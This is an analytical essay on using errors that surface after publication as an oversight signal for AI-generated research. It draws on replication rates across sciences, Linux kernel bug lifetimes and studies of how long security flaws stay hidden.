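# Delayed error discovery as an oversight signal for AI-generated research

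## Judging AI research by the errors that surface later

Delayed error discovery means learning that a research result is wrong only after its release, when other people use it, try to repeat it or criticise it. Scientists have long counted on this process, though Ioannidis (2012), in *Why Science Is Not Necessarily Self-Correcting*, disputes the traditional belief that attempts to repeat a wrong finding will sooner or later reveal the error. AI systems now write research papers, proofs and experiment code in large amounts. The same process could serve as oversight of these systems by helping people learn which results deserve trust and correct the systems that produced the bad ones.

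The usual alternative is to check work before release. In peer review, a journal or conference sends a manuscript to a few specialists, who advise on whether to accept it. An AI developer can also pay experts to grade a sample of a model's outputs, or run automated tests that compare a program's results with known answers. These checks happen before anyone relies on the work, but they miss many errors. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on scholarly publishing, describes an experiment in which investigators inserted nine major errors into each of three papers and sent them to more than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Reviewers found between 2.6 and 3 of the nine on average. According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, contained 100 fabricated citations, although three to five experts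 had read each paper. Looking up a citation takes a minute, so reviewers probably missed these more because they didn't check than because they couldn't have spotted them.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested AI reviewers on ten psychology papers containing 100 planted errors. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Litvak did not count false positives, so the study does not show how many sound passages the systems also flagged. Checking whether a paper's results can be reproduced is a different task from finding planted errors in its text. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites a randomised study of 103 teams that assessed the reproducibility of research. Teams of people scored 94%, people with AI assistance scored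 91%, and teams led by AI scored about 37%. AI-led teams may do better with newer models.

Waiting for errors to surface attracts interest partly because AI can produce more research than people have time to review. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of off-the-shelf coding agents (language models that use tools and run in a loop) a topic or a whole field and told them to make progress and not stop. Within a few weeks, on subscriptions costing 800 dollars a month, the agents produced material for 45 potential papers and 8 experimental programmes. At three working days per item, one person would need about 160 working days to review it all, and they think three days is probably too short. Peer review relies largely on volunteers, and in *The Verification Bottleneck*, Achim (2026) models what happens to the supply of reviewers' time when research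 gets cheaper to produce.

The other reason is that judging research can be nearly as hard as doing it. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, doubts that a giant team of average crowd workers could evaluate a new piece of string theory, even with the task split into small parts and AI systems debating the difficult ones. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, use the term "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" for work that has no clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They argue that in most fields, later research or real-world behaviour often reveals missed mistakes, but that waiting for this is too risky in safety research. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, says that in AI development it is hard to tell in isolation whether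 a research idea is good, but a good one eventually improves benchmark scores. Sometimes researchers can judge an idea only by trying it. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI-generated ideas lost more of their apparent merit than human ideas did once researchers carried them out.

### From an error to a response

An error that surfaces late changes how anyone treats an AI system only if a chain of six events is completed, and that chain breaks easily. The system makes an error, someone tests the result, the test exposes the error, the tester reports it, someone traces it to the system, and someone acts on that knowledge.

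Suppose an AI agent writes a paper on detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays and reports that its new classifier is right on 94% of test images. The agent's code assigned each image separately to the training set or the test set. Many patients have several X-rays, so images of the same person ended up in both sets, and the classifier scored well partly by recognizing patients. It would be right 82% of the time on new patients. The code runs without a warning, and two reviewers, who see only the text and tables, recommend acceptance.

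Anyone who saw the line of code would at least agree that this was an error. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that defects are fairly easy to define for code, while reasonable people may disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific paper. If the agent had split the data properly but overstated what the results mean for hospitals, critics and defenders could argue for years without agreeing on whether this was an error.

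Next, someone has to test the claim, and most likely nobody will. Dozens of similar classifiers exist, and a hospital that wants one may pick another. In psychology, Ioannidis thought it unlikely that replications made up more than 5% of the papers with original data. Anyone willing to test the claim also needs the materials to do so. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, found that 83% of the systems came with public code, but only 38% came with the random seeds and traces needed to rerun the agent's work exactly.

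Suppose a graduate student decides to check the result. She can download the code and data and run the analysis again, which is a reproduction, or test the claim with new or independent data, which is a replication. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines the terms in much the same way. Her reproduction gives 94%, because the faulty split is part of the code. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) describes the general problem: a tool's verdict applies to the script, formal theorem or simulation that it ran, and no tool establishes that this object matches the claim in the paper. Here the rerun confirms that the script outputs 94%, but the paper's claim was about patients. Her replication, on X-rays from another hospital, gives 80%, and she has to decide whether the paper was wrong or the other hospital's scanner is different.

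A graduate student who finds a bad data split in a paper's code may tell no one, drop the method and get on with her thesis. Ioannidis observes that independent replication has low status in psychology and that people who refute a colleague's claim can expect trouble instead of credit. She also can't count on the original authors to correct the paper. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*, a report from a project on psychologists' loss of confidence in their own findings, notes that scientists often cling to earlier results.

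If she posts a public comment, it attaches to a paper that lists two human authors. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) cites large-scale evidence that journals' policies on AI use have not produced reliable disclosure. Chan and colleagues add that most outputs will be partly human and partly AI work, so organisations may need to build systems that label the AI-generated portions. Even an honest note that the authors used an AI assistant leaves out the model, its version and its instructions, so it would not show whether one of the human authors told the agent to split the data by image.

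Someone then has to act on the error. The journal can attach a correction, hospitals can stop using the classifier, and the AI developer can add the case to its training data or restrict what the agent does unsupervised. Any of these can happen without the others. The journal may publish its correction, but the developer, which replaced that model a year ago, may never hear of it, and other agents may keep copying the code from a public repository.

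### How much comes to light, and when

Three quantities describe the middle of the chain. Coverage is the share of results that anyone tests in a way that could expose an error. Sensitivity is the chance that a test of a wrong result shows it to be wrong, which depends on the kind of test. The student's reproduction could have caught a mistyped table but not the bad split. Detection delay is the time from when a wrong result is released to when its error is publicly reported. It can be long even for results that people use. Gusev and Bernal Neira mention the generalised quantum Stein's lemma, a widely used theorem published in 2010 whose proof was found to have a gap thirteen years later.

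Tests can also raise false alarms, reporting that a correct result is wrong. Ioannidis calls this "false nonreplication" and suggests that it may happen when replications have too little statistical power or biases of their own. Automated checkers raise false alarms too. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), human experts reviewed 316 possible mistakes that an AI checker had flagged in published AI papers and confirmed 263, so about one flag in six was a false alarm.

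Detection probability, written d(t), is the chance that a wrong result's error has come to light by time t after release. A simple model multiplies the pieces:

d(t) = c × s × F(t)

Here c is coverage, s is sensitivity, and F(t) is the share of all eventual tests that people have finished and reported by time t. If c = 0.2, s = 0.8 and F = 0.5 after three years, then d = 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08.

Suppose 100 papers are wrong. Other researchers will eventually test 20 of them, and after three years they have tested and reported on 10, finding errors in 8 and missing them in 2. The remaining 92 papers contain hidden errors, meaning errors that nobody has reported. Of these papers, 80 will never be tested, 10 are still waiting for a test, and 2 have passed one. Waiting longer can expose errors only in the 10 that are still waiting. Once all 20 papers have been tested and reported on (F = 1),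 d stops rising at c × s, or 0.16. Perfect tests would raise that ceiling to 0.20, while doubling coverage would raise it to 0.32, so the main shortage in this example is of people who run tests.

The formula is accurate only if its inputs are. Coverage has to be measured for wrong results, and it may differ from the average if testers choose papers that look suspicious or are famous. F has to be measured for tests that find an error. If refutations take longer to publish than confirmations, basing F on all tests makes d too high. F also never reaches 1 if some tests are never reported. Finally, d covers only the steps up to the public report. If people trace half of the exposed errors to the right system, and half of those lead to some change, the 8 exposures produce 2 responses.

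### Correcting a result, training a model, trusting a system

What counts as a good enough signal depends on what people want to do with it.

Correcting a single result requires the least evidence. One sound report identifying the bad split is enough, whether a person or an AI wrote the code, and even if 80 other papers went untested. The harm depends on how much other work, or how many patients, relied on the classifier before the report came.

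Training a model on late verdicts is much more demanding. A developer needs many verdicts, each tied to a particular output, and needs them early enough to improve a model still in use. Carlsmith notes that outcomes over long horizons take a lot of real time to collect and can be scarce. Delayed feedback can work when it arrives soon after each task and covers every task, as in *Learning on the Job* (2026). Its agents have fixed weights and learn from feedback given after each task ends. The weakest form of this feedback is a single bit that records whether the final state of a database is correct. Published research does not get feedback this prompt or complete. In the example of 100 wrong papers, a developer who treated the absence of a reported error as success would reward the model for 92 of them.

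False alarms make this worse. Suppose a system writes 1,000 papers, 100 of them wrong, and outsiders eventually test a fifth of the wrong papers and a fifth of the correct ones. With a sensitivity of 0.8, they expose 16 of the 20 wrong papers they test. If they also wrongly reject 5% of the 180 correct papers they test, that adds 9 false alarms, and more than a third of the 25 negative verdicts would penalise correct work.

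Deciding how far to trust an AI system requires an estimate of the proportion of its papers that contain errors, but not a verdict on every paper. Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. A reader can judge a string theory textbook by working through its claims, or by its authors' reputation and the review it went through. A history of late-surfacing errors is evidence about the process. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that an AI agent has no reputation to lose, but that people can measure its record directly, which gives them a firmer basis for trust than a reputation that hardly anyone checks.

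A count of known errors isn't enough to judge a system's research, because the number of wrong papers it implies depends on d, the probability that a wrong paper's error has surfaced. If 8 errors have surfaced in a system's 1,000 papers and d is 0.08, the best guess is that about 100 of the papers are wrong. If coverage was 0.05 rather than 0.2, d falls to 0.02, and the best guess rises to about 400. Chan and colleagues therefore propose that AI companies take random subsets of their systems' research outputs and record, for each output, whether and how a person reviewed it, what defects it had, how severe they were and when they came to light. The age of the evidence also matters, because three-year-old verdicts on a model are useful for judging its successor only to the extent that the two make the same kinds of mistake.

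## How much published research is ever tested again

Human science has the longest record for estimating coverage, but there is no complete list of the claims that other researchers have tested. Most researchers who study the question have instead counted replication articles, and found very few.

### Counts of replication articles

In *Replications in Psychology Research*, Makel and colleagues (2012) searched everything published since 1900 in the 100 psychology journals with the highest impact factors. About 1.6% of the publications used the term "replication". They read a random 500 of these and judged 68% to be actual replications, which gives an overall rate of 1.07%. A later, stricter search of 100 leading psychology journals from 2010 to 2021 counted only articles in which a direct replication, meaning a close repeat of an earlier study, was a main contribution. A keyword search and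 manual check found 169 such articles among 84,834, or 0.2%.

Rates in some other fields are lower still. Makel and Plucker (2014), in *Facts Are More Important Than Novelty*, found that replications made up 0.13% of everything published in the top 100 education journals. *Rate and success of study replication in ecology and evolution* reports 9 true replications among 38,730 papers, or about 0.02%.

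Counts like these usually start with a word search, and *Estimating the Prevalence of Replication Research Is Challenging* (2026) argues that database searches miss most psychology replications. Databases hold few details about each article, so a search can easily miss a replication mentioned only in the methods section. The article's author sampled 1,224 psychology articles from before 2012 without searching a database first. Nearly 20% used "replication" or a related word to state an aim, report duplicating an earlier study's methods or describe re-examining its findings. Database searches missed over 80% of the articles whose authors identified a replication. Authors also often described retesting a result without using the word.

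Earlier estimates of the share of behavioural research that contains a replication ranged from 1% to 76%, according to the same article. They covered different disciplines, used different sections of the papers and accepted different words and study features as signs of a replication. Estimates for economics range from 0.1% to 60%, and *Do Economists Replicate?* (Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer, 2023) attributes this spread mainly to differences in definition. The 0.1% is the share of papers in the top 50 economics journals from 1974 to 2014 that were themselves replications. The 60% is the share of empirical papers in one volume of the *American Economic Review* that later papers had replicated, checked for robustness or extended, and an extension may test only a closely related hypothesis.

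Exposing errors depends on how many different papers get tested, since ten replications of one famous experiment cover only one result. The test must also be able to contradict the original claim. A psychologist who borrows a questionnaire from an earlier study has duplicated its methods and might count towards the 20%, but her results may have no bearing on what that study found. The 20% therefore overstates how much testing happens, while the 0.2% understates it, because a test that takes up one experiment in a longer paper can expose an error as well as a dedicated article can. Holzmeister, Camerer and colleagues (2026), in *From Replication Rates to Replication Evidence*, say that many papers test an earlier hypothesis with a new design and new data but are never labelled replications, possibly because authors expect the label to hurt their chances of publication.

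Someone also has to report the test in a way that readers can connect to the original. Ankel-Peters and colleagues use the term "policing replications" for papers, including reanalyses of the original data, that directly challenge an earlier empirical paper and discuss it in the title or abstract. They found 259 such papers out of 29,682 in the top 50 economics journals between 2010 and 2020, or 0.9%. *Tracking and mainstreaming replications in the social, cognitive, and behavioral sciences* (Hartmann, Azevedo and colleagues, 2025) reports that psychology researchers often repeat a main effect before studying what strengthens or weakens it, but that failed attempts usually go unpublished. It cites a survey in which 70% of researchers said they had failed to replicate a finding at least once.

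### How many papers get tested

Sampling original papers and looking for later tests of them gives a more direct estimate of coverage. Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating the Prevalence of Transparency and Reproducibility-Related Research Practices in Psychology (2014–2017)*, drew 250 psychology articles at random. Ten of the 188 that analysed data, about 5%, claimed to include a replication. Among the 183 articles with primary data, the team found only one that a later paper had cited and claimed to replicate, after a median follow-up of about three years. One case is too few to give a precise rate, but the difference between it and the 5% suggests that psychologists mostly replicate older or better-known work.

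Some of the 183 articles got a weaker kind of scrutiny. Systematic reviews included 21 of them, and meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, included another 12. Pooling can show that one result is out of line with the rest but is much less likely to reveal a flaw that all the studies share.

In biomedicine, *Reproducible Research Practices and Transparency across the Biomedical Literature* reports that later papers had replicated at least part of the findings of 8 of 259 articles (3.1%). A follow-up on articles from 2015 to 2017, *Reproducible research practices, transparency, and open access data in the biomedical literature*, found that this was true of 2 of 97.

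Papers in the most prominent journals get more attention. For *Assessing the Rate of Replication in Economics*, Berry, Coffman and colleagues (2017) read 1,546 papers in leading economics journals that cited the 70 empirical papers in the 2010 volume of the *American Economic Review*. For 20 of the 70 (29%), at least one citing paper had results that bore directly on whether the original was right. Just over half of the behavioural and experimental papers had such a follow-up, compared with 12% to 33% in other fields. Papers gained their first follow-ups at a steady rate over the six years studied, so a longer wait would probably have found more. The definition of a follow-up is generous, though, as none of the 52 was designed specifically to check the original.

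The earlier example of 100 wrong papers assumed a coverage of 0.2. That may be about right for a leading economics journal under the generous definition. For an ordinary psychology or biomedical paper, the samples suggest a coverage between 0.005 and 0.03, although counting unlabelled tests and allowing more time would raise it. With coverage of 0.03 and the same sensitivity of 0.8, tests would eventually expose two or three of the 100 wrong papers instead of 16. Coverage would fall further if AI systems produced many more papers and people ran no more tests.

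Specialists don't reliably know which results have passed a test. Berry and colleagues asked 58 researchers about a paper they had cited, and almost three-quarters thought that it had at least one published replication. Their average confidence was 35 on a scale from 0 (a complete guess) to 100 (very sure).

### What tests find when researchers run them

Testing so few papers again would matter little if nearly all of them passed. The largest recent evidence comes from SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA to study the credibility of social and behavioural science. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) attempted to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers in 54 journals, starting from a random sample of papers published between 2009 and 2018. Each claim was a positive result, meaning the original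 researchers had reported an effect. The replicators used the original materials where they could, had their plans reviewed in advance, and usually had samples large enough to almost always detect an effect of the original size.

Counting each paper once, 49.3% replicated, meaning the new result was statistically significant and followed the original pattern. Another 40.4% showed no significant effect, and 9.7% showed a significant effect with an opposing pattern. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, so the share of variation in one variable explained by the other fell from about 6% to 1%.

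The success rate depends heavily on the criterion used. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria, and the rates ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The most lenient criterion combines the original data with the new data, so the original result contributes to its own confirmation. The strictest requires the original estimate to lie within the replication's margin of error, so a real effect that is half as large as originally estimated can fail. A developer who turned these replications into training labels for an AI system would mark about a quarter of the papers as failures under the most lenient criterion and almost three-quarters under the strictest.

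Some replications fail even though the original finding is true, but a single attempt can still be strong evidence. Holzmeister and colleagues cite an estimate based on an earlier project that repeated 100 psychology studies. One successful replication raised the median probability that a hypothesis was true from 56% to 98%, and one failure lowered it to 6%. These probabilities depend on how plausible the hypotheses were beforehand.

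If half of all positive claims would fail replication and researchers try to replicate 3% of such claims, then about 500 of every 1,000 claims would fail, but researchers would find only about 15 of those failures. The two rates come from different fields, so this is only a rough estimate. Funding alone doesn't quickly increase the number of replications. Of the 1,500 papers eligible for replication in SCORE, teams started work on 198 and finished 164. The main limits were time, cost and available expertise.

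Rerunning the original analysis takes fewer resources, but it requires the original data. The companion study, *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026), looked for the data behind 600 papers and obtained data from authors for 146, or 24.3%. The share was 54% in political science and 3% in education. The team rebuilt the datasets for some other papers from public or other original sources, and assessed 145 papers in all. Of these, 52.6% reproduced precisely and 72.1% reproduced at least approximately, meaning every number came within 15% of the published one, or within 0.05 for p-values. The results depended strongly on which materials the analysts had.

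| What the analysts had | Papers (approx.) | Reproduced precisely | Reproduced at least approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' data and code | 83 | 75% | 88% |
| Authors' data only | 22 | 43% | 73% |
| Source data, from which they rebuilt the dataset | 40 | 11% | 38% |

Some of the failures in the last row are probably due more to vague descriptions of methods than to wrong numbers, because an analyst who has to guess how the authors cleaned their data may guess wrong. For the other papers, a mismatch is better evidence of a mistake in the code, the tables or the record keeping.

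Results look better at journals that require authors to publish their data and code. In *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, Brodeur and colleagues (2026) organised checks of 110 papers from 12 leading journals with this requirement. About 85% were reproducible. The checkers then tested robustness by reanalysing the data with different but reasonable choices, such as dropping outliers or adding control variables. Of the estimates that had been statistically significant, 72% stayed significant in the same direction. Brodeur and colleagues warn that the sample is highly selective and may give an upper bound on reproducibility. A smaller study by Campbell and colleagues covered 17 non-experimental papers from the *American Economic Review*. On average, 51% of the robustness tests were significant, with individual papers ranging from 0% to 93%, according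 to Marginal Revolution's *The robustness reproducibility of the American Economic Review* (2025).

Brodeur and colleagues also provide rare evidence on how sensitive these checks are. Teams with more coding experience found lower robustness, and the researchers interpret this to mean that experienced people are better at spotting fragile results. Two papers that have each passed one check may therefore have received very different scrutiny.

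A successful replication can also leave plain mistakes undetected. Clearer Thinking repeats studies from recent psychology papers that it picks at random from top journals. Its *Three Surprises From Attempting To Replicate Recent Studies in Top Psychology Journals*, updated in May 2026, reports that 10 of the first 12 replications completely or mostly succeeded. That is well above the SCORE rate and may mean that psychology has improved, though 12 papers are too few to be sure. Yet 8 of the 12 papers contained errors or imprecise reporting, with major problems in 3 of them. The team found miscalculated variables, wrong statistical tests and mistakes in key survey questions because it also read the materials and analysis closely, which someone who only collects new data might not do.

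### When use counts as a test

Papers are cited far more often than they are replicated, so the share of research that is tested again would look much higher if being cited or built upon counted as a test. Berry and colleagues found that only 52 of the 1,546 citing papers they examined, or 3.4%, bore directly on whether the cited result was true. Including robustness tests and extensions raised the share to 11%. Many papers are also rarely cited. Half of the psychology articles that Hardwicke and colleagues examined had three citations or fewer.

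Using a published claim tests it only if the results would look different were the claim false. Suppose a study reports that a reminder letter gets more people to pay their taxes, and a second team wants to know whether a friendlier letter works better. If the team sends the original letter to one group, the friendlier letter to another and nothing to a third, it will also find out whether the original letter works. If it drops the third group to save money, it will learn which letter works better but not whether either works at all. Both versions of the study would cite the original paper in the same way.

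Building on an idea in a new setting often tests even less. Ankel-Peters and colleagues give the example of a study of how social learning affects demand for a water-saving technology in India. Berry and colleagues had coded it as a replication of a paper on how pineapple farmers in Ghana learn about fertilizer from one another. Farmers in India could learn from their neighbours even if the analysis of the Ghanaian data was wrong.

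Technical work has the same division. A rival team could train its own pneumonia classifier on the faulty split from the earlier example, report 95% and cite the original 94% as the baseline. The error would then go undetected in a second paper. A hospital that compared the classifier's answers with its patients' eventual diagnoses would find a much lower score, though it might blame its own installation instead of the paper.

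A high citation count is weak evidence that a result has survived a test. Holzmeister and colleagues review three studies of whether replication outcomes affect citations. Two found no effect, and the third found a 14% decline after failed replications. If most citations came from people whose own work had confirmed the result, they should drop sharply after a failure.

Papers with more citations are more likely to be replicated. In Berry and colleagues' sample, every paper with more than 100 citations had at least one replication, and ten extra citations raised a paper's chance of having one by about five percentage points. Errors in little-cited papers are therefore the least likely to surface, although each of those papers probably misleads fewer people.

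## How long defects stay hidden in software

Researchers retest few papers, so science has few cases in which both an error and its discovery can be dated, while software has more than a hundred thousand. Programmers keep source code in version-control systems such as git, which store every change, called a commit, with its author, date and a unique identifier. A developer who repairs a defect, or bug, also records the repair as a commit, and can list in it the earlier commit that caused the bug. The time between the two commits is the bug's lifetime. Popular software also runs constantly on many machines, so its bugs have many chances to cause visible effects.

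A bug's lifetime is close to its detection delay but not identical. The lifetime starts when a developer introduces the bug, which may be weeks before users receive the change, and ends when the bug is fixed rather than when it is first reported publicly.

### What 125,183 kernel bugs show

The Linux kernel is the core of the operating system on Android phones and many servers. When its developers fix a bug, they often add a "Fixes:" line to the commit that identifies the earlier commit that introduced the bug. For *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, Qu (2026) wrote a program that searched the kernel's git history since 2005 for these lines and calculated each bug's lifetime as the time between the two commits. It found 125,183 bugs, of which 123,696 had usable lifetimes.

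The median bug lasted 0.7 years, but a few very long-lived bugs raised the average to 2.1 years. Developers fixed 57% of all bugs within a year, but 13.5% lasted more than five years and 4.2% more than ten. The oldest, in code for configuring network hardware, lasted 20.7 years.

Another bug stayed in the kernel's network-filtering code for 19 years. A developer introduced it in August 2006 while fixing something else. In one rare situation, the kernel recorded two uses of an object but later cancelled only one, so it never freed the memory. The developer who fixed the bug in August 2025 could trigger it by running a particular test script in a loop for about 20 minutes. Apparently nobody had run that test for long enough before, although the code had run on millions of machines.

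Bug lifetimes differ widely between parts of the kernel. The average was 4.2 years in drivers for the CAN bus, a network used in cars and industrial machines, and 4.0 years in SCTP, a niche internet protocol. It was 1.4 years in graphics code and 1.1 years in BPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel. Qu suggests that the niche code gets less testing, while graphics and BPF have dedicated fuzzing, automated testing that feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs.

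Some of this spread may come from record keeping. In *Fixes tags in networking*, error27 (2025), a reader of the Linux news site LWN, points out that networking developers had to use the tags before others did. Many other teams now fold quick fixes into the original commit, which keeps short-lived bugs out of the history and makes a team's average bug lifetime look longer.

In a follow-up, *Who Writes the Bugs?*, Qu (2026) compared bugs by who fixed them. The developers who wrote the code fixed 29.7% of the bugs, after an average of 0.88 years, compared with 2.59 years for bugs that someone else fixed. Qu concludes that developers should keep long-term responsibility for their code. That may be good advice, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. Developers are most likely to be working on code in the months after writing it, and after ten years many have left. Someone else will therefore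 usually fix a bug that surfaces late, even if the code's author is no better than others at finding bugs.

Qu also identifies 117 "super-reviewers" whose fixes came after 1.1 years on average, and proposes sending them the riskiest changes first. But Qu selected them partly for their short averages, and the two fastest of the top ten work mainly on graphics code, where fuzzing exposes bugs early anyway.

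Few of the 125,183 bugs are known security flaws. Only 158 records include a CVE identifier, which labels an entry in a public catalogue of security flaws. That is certainly an undercount, since an earlier study matched 1,473 such entries to kernel fixes, but even that would be little more than 1% of Qu's total. It's FOSS's *Linux Kernel Bugs Hide for 2+ Years on Average* warns that Qu's study covers bugs of all kinds, although Qu often calls them vulnerabilities.

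Only 28% of the roughly 448,000 kernel commits that mention a fix have a proper tag, and Qu thinks the tagged bugs tend to be the more serious ones. Some of the tagged bugs also never reached users. In version 6.0, according to LWN, 2,784 commits had tags, and 672 of these fixed bugs that developers had introduced while preparing that same version. Counting only bugs that reached a released kernel would therefore probably raise the average above 2.1 years.

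### Why recent bugs look short-lived

Qu's most hopeful finding is that developers now catch bugs much sooner. They found 69% of the bugs from 2022 within a year, compared with 0% of the bugs from 2010. The last column below adds the longest lifetime a bug from each year could have had when Qu collected the data in January 2026.

| Year of introduction | Known bugs | Average lifetime | Found within a year | Longest possible lifetime |
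|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1,033 | 9.9 years | 0% | 16 years |
| 2014 | 3,991 | 3.9 years | 31% | 12 years |
| 2018 | 11,334 | 1.7 years | 54% | 8 years |
| 2022 | 11,090 | 0.8 years | 69% | 4 years |

The average lifetimes are not comparable because the data are censored, meaning they omit errors that will be found only after the observation period ends. A bug from 2022 that someone finds in 2032 will have lasted ten years, but it was not in the data in January 2026. Every 2022 bug in the table had lasted at most four years, so the average had to be low. Qu points this out and recommends comparing the share of bugs found within a year instead, which Qu says shows real progress.

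That share has the same problem. The 69% is about 7,650 of 11,090 bugs. The 7,650 will hardly change, since everyone has had a full year to find those bugs, but the 11,090 will grow as other bugs from 2022 surface. If 4,000 more surface, the share will fall to 51%, below the current figure for 2018. That many is plausible because almost a fifth of the bugs developers fixed in 2025 were more than five years old.

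The 0% for 2010 has a different cause, which is that the tag did not yet exist in its current form. LWN traces the first one to October 2013, and only two commits in that version of the kernel used one to identify a bug from an earlier version. A developer who fixed a 2010 bug within a year did so by the end of 2011, almost two years too early to tag the fix. LWN's *Bugs fixed and introduced in each kernel release* lists no tagged fixes in the versions from 2010, although later tags identify bugs in them. Qu's data can therefore include a 2010 bug only if it lasted almost three years or more, so the share found within a year would be 0% however fast the developers had been.

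The figure for 2014 is probably too low as well. Keller (2014) added the "new" tag to the kernel's instructions for contributors, *Documentation/SubmittingPatches*, only that year, so many quick fixes must have gone untagged. Developers may well have become faster, because automated testing tools have spread since 2015, but the rise from 0% to 69% isn't evidence of that.

*lifetime of coding mistakes in the linux kernel* (2025), an analysis of 90,760 kernel fixes, excludes the years before the tags existed by starting with version 3.12, when they first appeared. It groups mistakes by the version that introduced them. An analyst could then follow every group for the same length of time, for example by counting only the bugs found within three years of their introduction and checking how many of these were found in the first year. Bugs from 2018 and 2022 have both had three full years, so the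 comparison would be fair in that respect, but it would leave out every bug that takes longer to find.

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, can combine cases followed for different lengths of time. Suppose a team knows of ten security flaws that are still secret. Outsiders discover two within a year of the team finding them, so 80% stay hidden for that year. The team has watched four of the remaining eight for only one year, so those four leave the calculation after the first year and count neither as found nor as permanently hidden. In the second year, outsiders discover one of the last four, so 75% of those stay hidden. The estimated chance of staying hidden for two years is 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6. Simply counting three discoveries among ten flaws would give 0.7.

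This method needs a list of the flaws that are still hidden. The team in the example has that list, but kernel developers don't. A bug that nobody ever finds leaves no date in the history, and no statistical method can recover its lifetime from the bugs that people found, so the average of 2.1 years describes only found bugs. In the earlier formula, d(t) = c × s × F(t), kernel data can help estimate F(t), the speed at which the eventual discoveries arrive, but not c × s, the share of errors that anyone will ever discover.

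The same gap affects tools that learn from past discoveries. Qu trained a model called VulnBERT to recognise commits that introduce bugs, and it caught 92.2% of those in a test set from 2024. The test set contained only bugs that someone had already found, so the model's success rate on undiscovered bugs is unknown.

### How long security flaws last

Researchers have studied security flaws for longer, mostly before AI systems could search for them well. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) collected 5,914 publicly catalogued flaws from 11 open-source projects. Most fixes didn't name the commit that caused the flaw, so the team estimated its date from a weighted average of when developers had last changed the lines around the fix. On 1,171 flaws with a known origin, this method overestimated the average lifetime by 117 days. Estimates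 for individual flaws were often wrong by years, so the team reported only averages over at least 20 flaws.

The average lifetime was about four years. It was roughly two years in Chromium, the code behind Google's Chrome browser, and seven in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. In the Linux kernel it was 4.7 years, more than twice Qu's average for kernel bugs of all kinds. Many security flaws have no effect until an attacker supplies the right input. Selection probably adds to the difference, because a flaw that developers fix before the next release often never gets a CVE identifier.

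Lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, so among flaws that people eventually find, around 22% of those still hidden are found each year, however old they are. With this distribution, F(t) is 0.52 after three years, close to the one half in the earlier example of 100 wrong papers, and about 0.91 after ten.

The best historical evidence on flaws that remain secret is a RAND Corporation study, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017). It uses data on 207 exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws, obtained from a private group that had collected them between 2002 and 2016. Unlike kernel researchers, Ablon and Bogart could include hidden flaws in a survival analysis, because many of the flaws behind these exploits were still unknown to the public.

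The analysis covered 127 of the exploits. Half of the flaws were expected to become public within 5.07 years of the group finding them. The average was 6.9 years, with a margin of error from 5.4 to 8.8. A quarter became public within a year and a half, and another quarter stayed hidden for more than nine and a half years. These times don't include how long each flaw had been in the code before the group found it.

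Ablon and Bogart also estimated how often other people found the same flaws. In a typical year, outsiders discovered and disclosed 5.76% of the group's collection, and over all 14 years about 40%. The yearly figure is lower than the 13% or 14% implied by the survival analysis, which found an average life of 6.9 years, but it is a median over calendar years and covers more exploits, including some whose status was uncertain. By either measure, one skilled team can know about a flaw for years before anyone else reports it.

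Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cautions that the dataset is small and possibly unusual, and that public disclosure is only a proxy for rediscovery. An intelligence agency that found one of these flaws would probably have kept it secret too.

Developers removed 21 of the 207 flaws while rewriting code for other reasons, with no sign that they had recognised a security problem. Similarly, if a later paper replaces a faulty method with a better one, the error stops doing damage, but nobody learns that the earlier paper was wrong.

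### When a new tool finds old bugs

Discovery also depends on the available tools. Alexopoulos and colleagues reasoned that when a project starts fuzzing, the average lifetime of the flaws it fixes should first rise, as fuzzing exposes old ones, and then fall, as fuzzing catches new ones early. They did not find this pattern in the Linux kernel after modern fuzzers became common around 2016. One reason may be that fuzzing did not expose all the old flaws at once. A researcher who fuzzed the kernel's USB code reported a batch of flaws in 2017 and another in 2019, and an improved tool later found more in code that others had already fuzzed extensively.

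AI systems produced a much larger burst of discoveries in 2026. On 7 April, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. Reports of its findings range from thousands of vulnerabilities (Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated*, 2026) to tens of thousands of bugs (Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*, 2026). Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could secure their software.

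The effect soon appeared in public records. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) counted the serious flaws reported by 21 notable organisations. The number was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Some were subtle bugs that had survived for years in heavily tested software. The number rose because the organisations searched their existing code harder and with better tools, not because they had started writing worse code.

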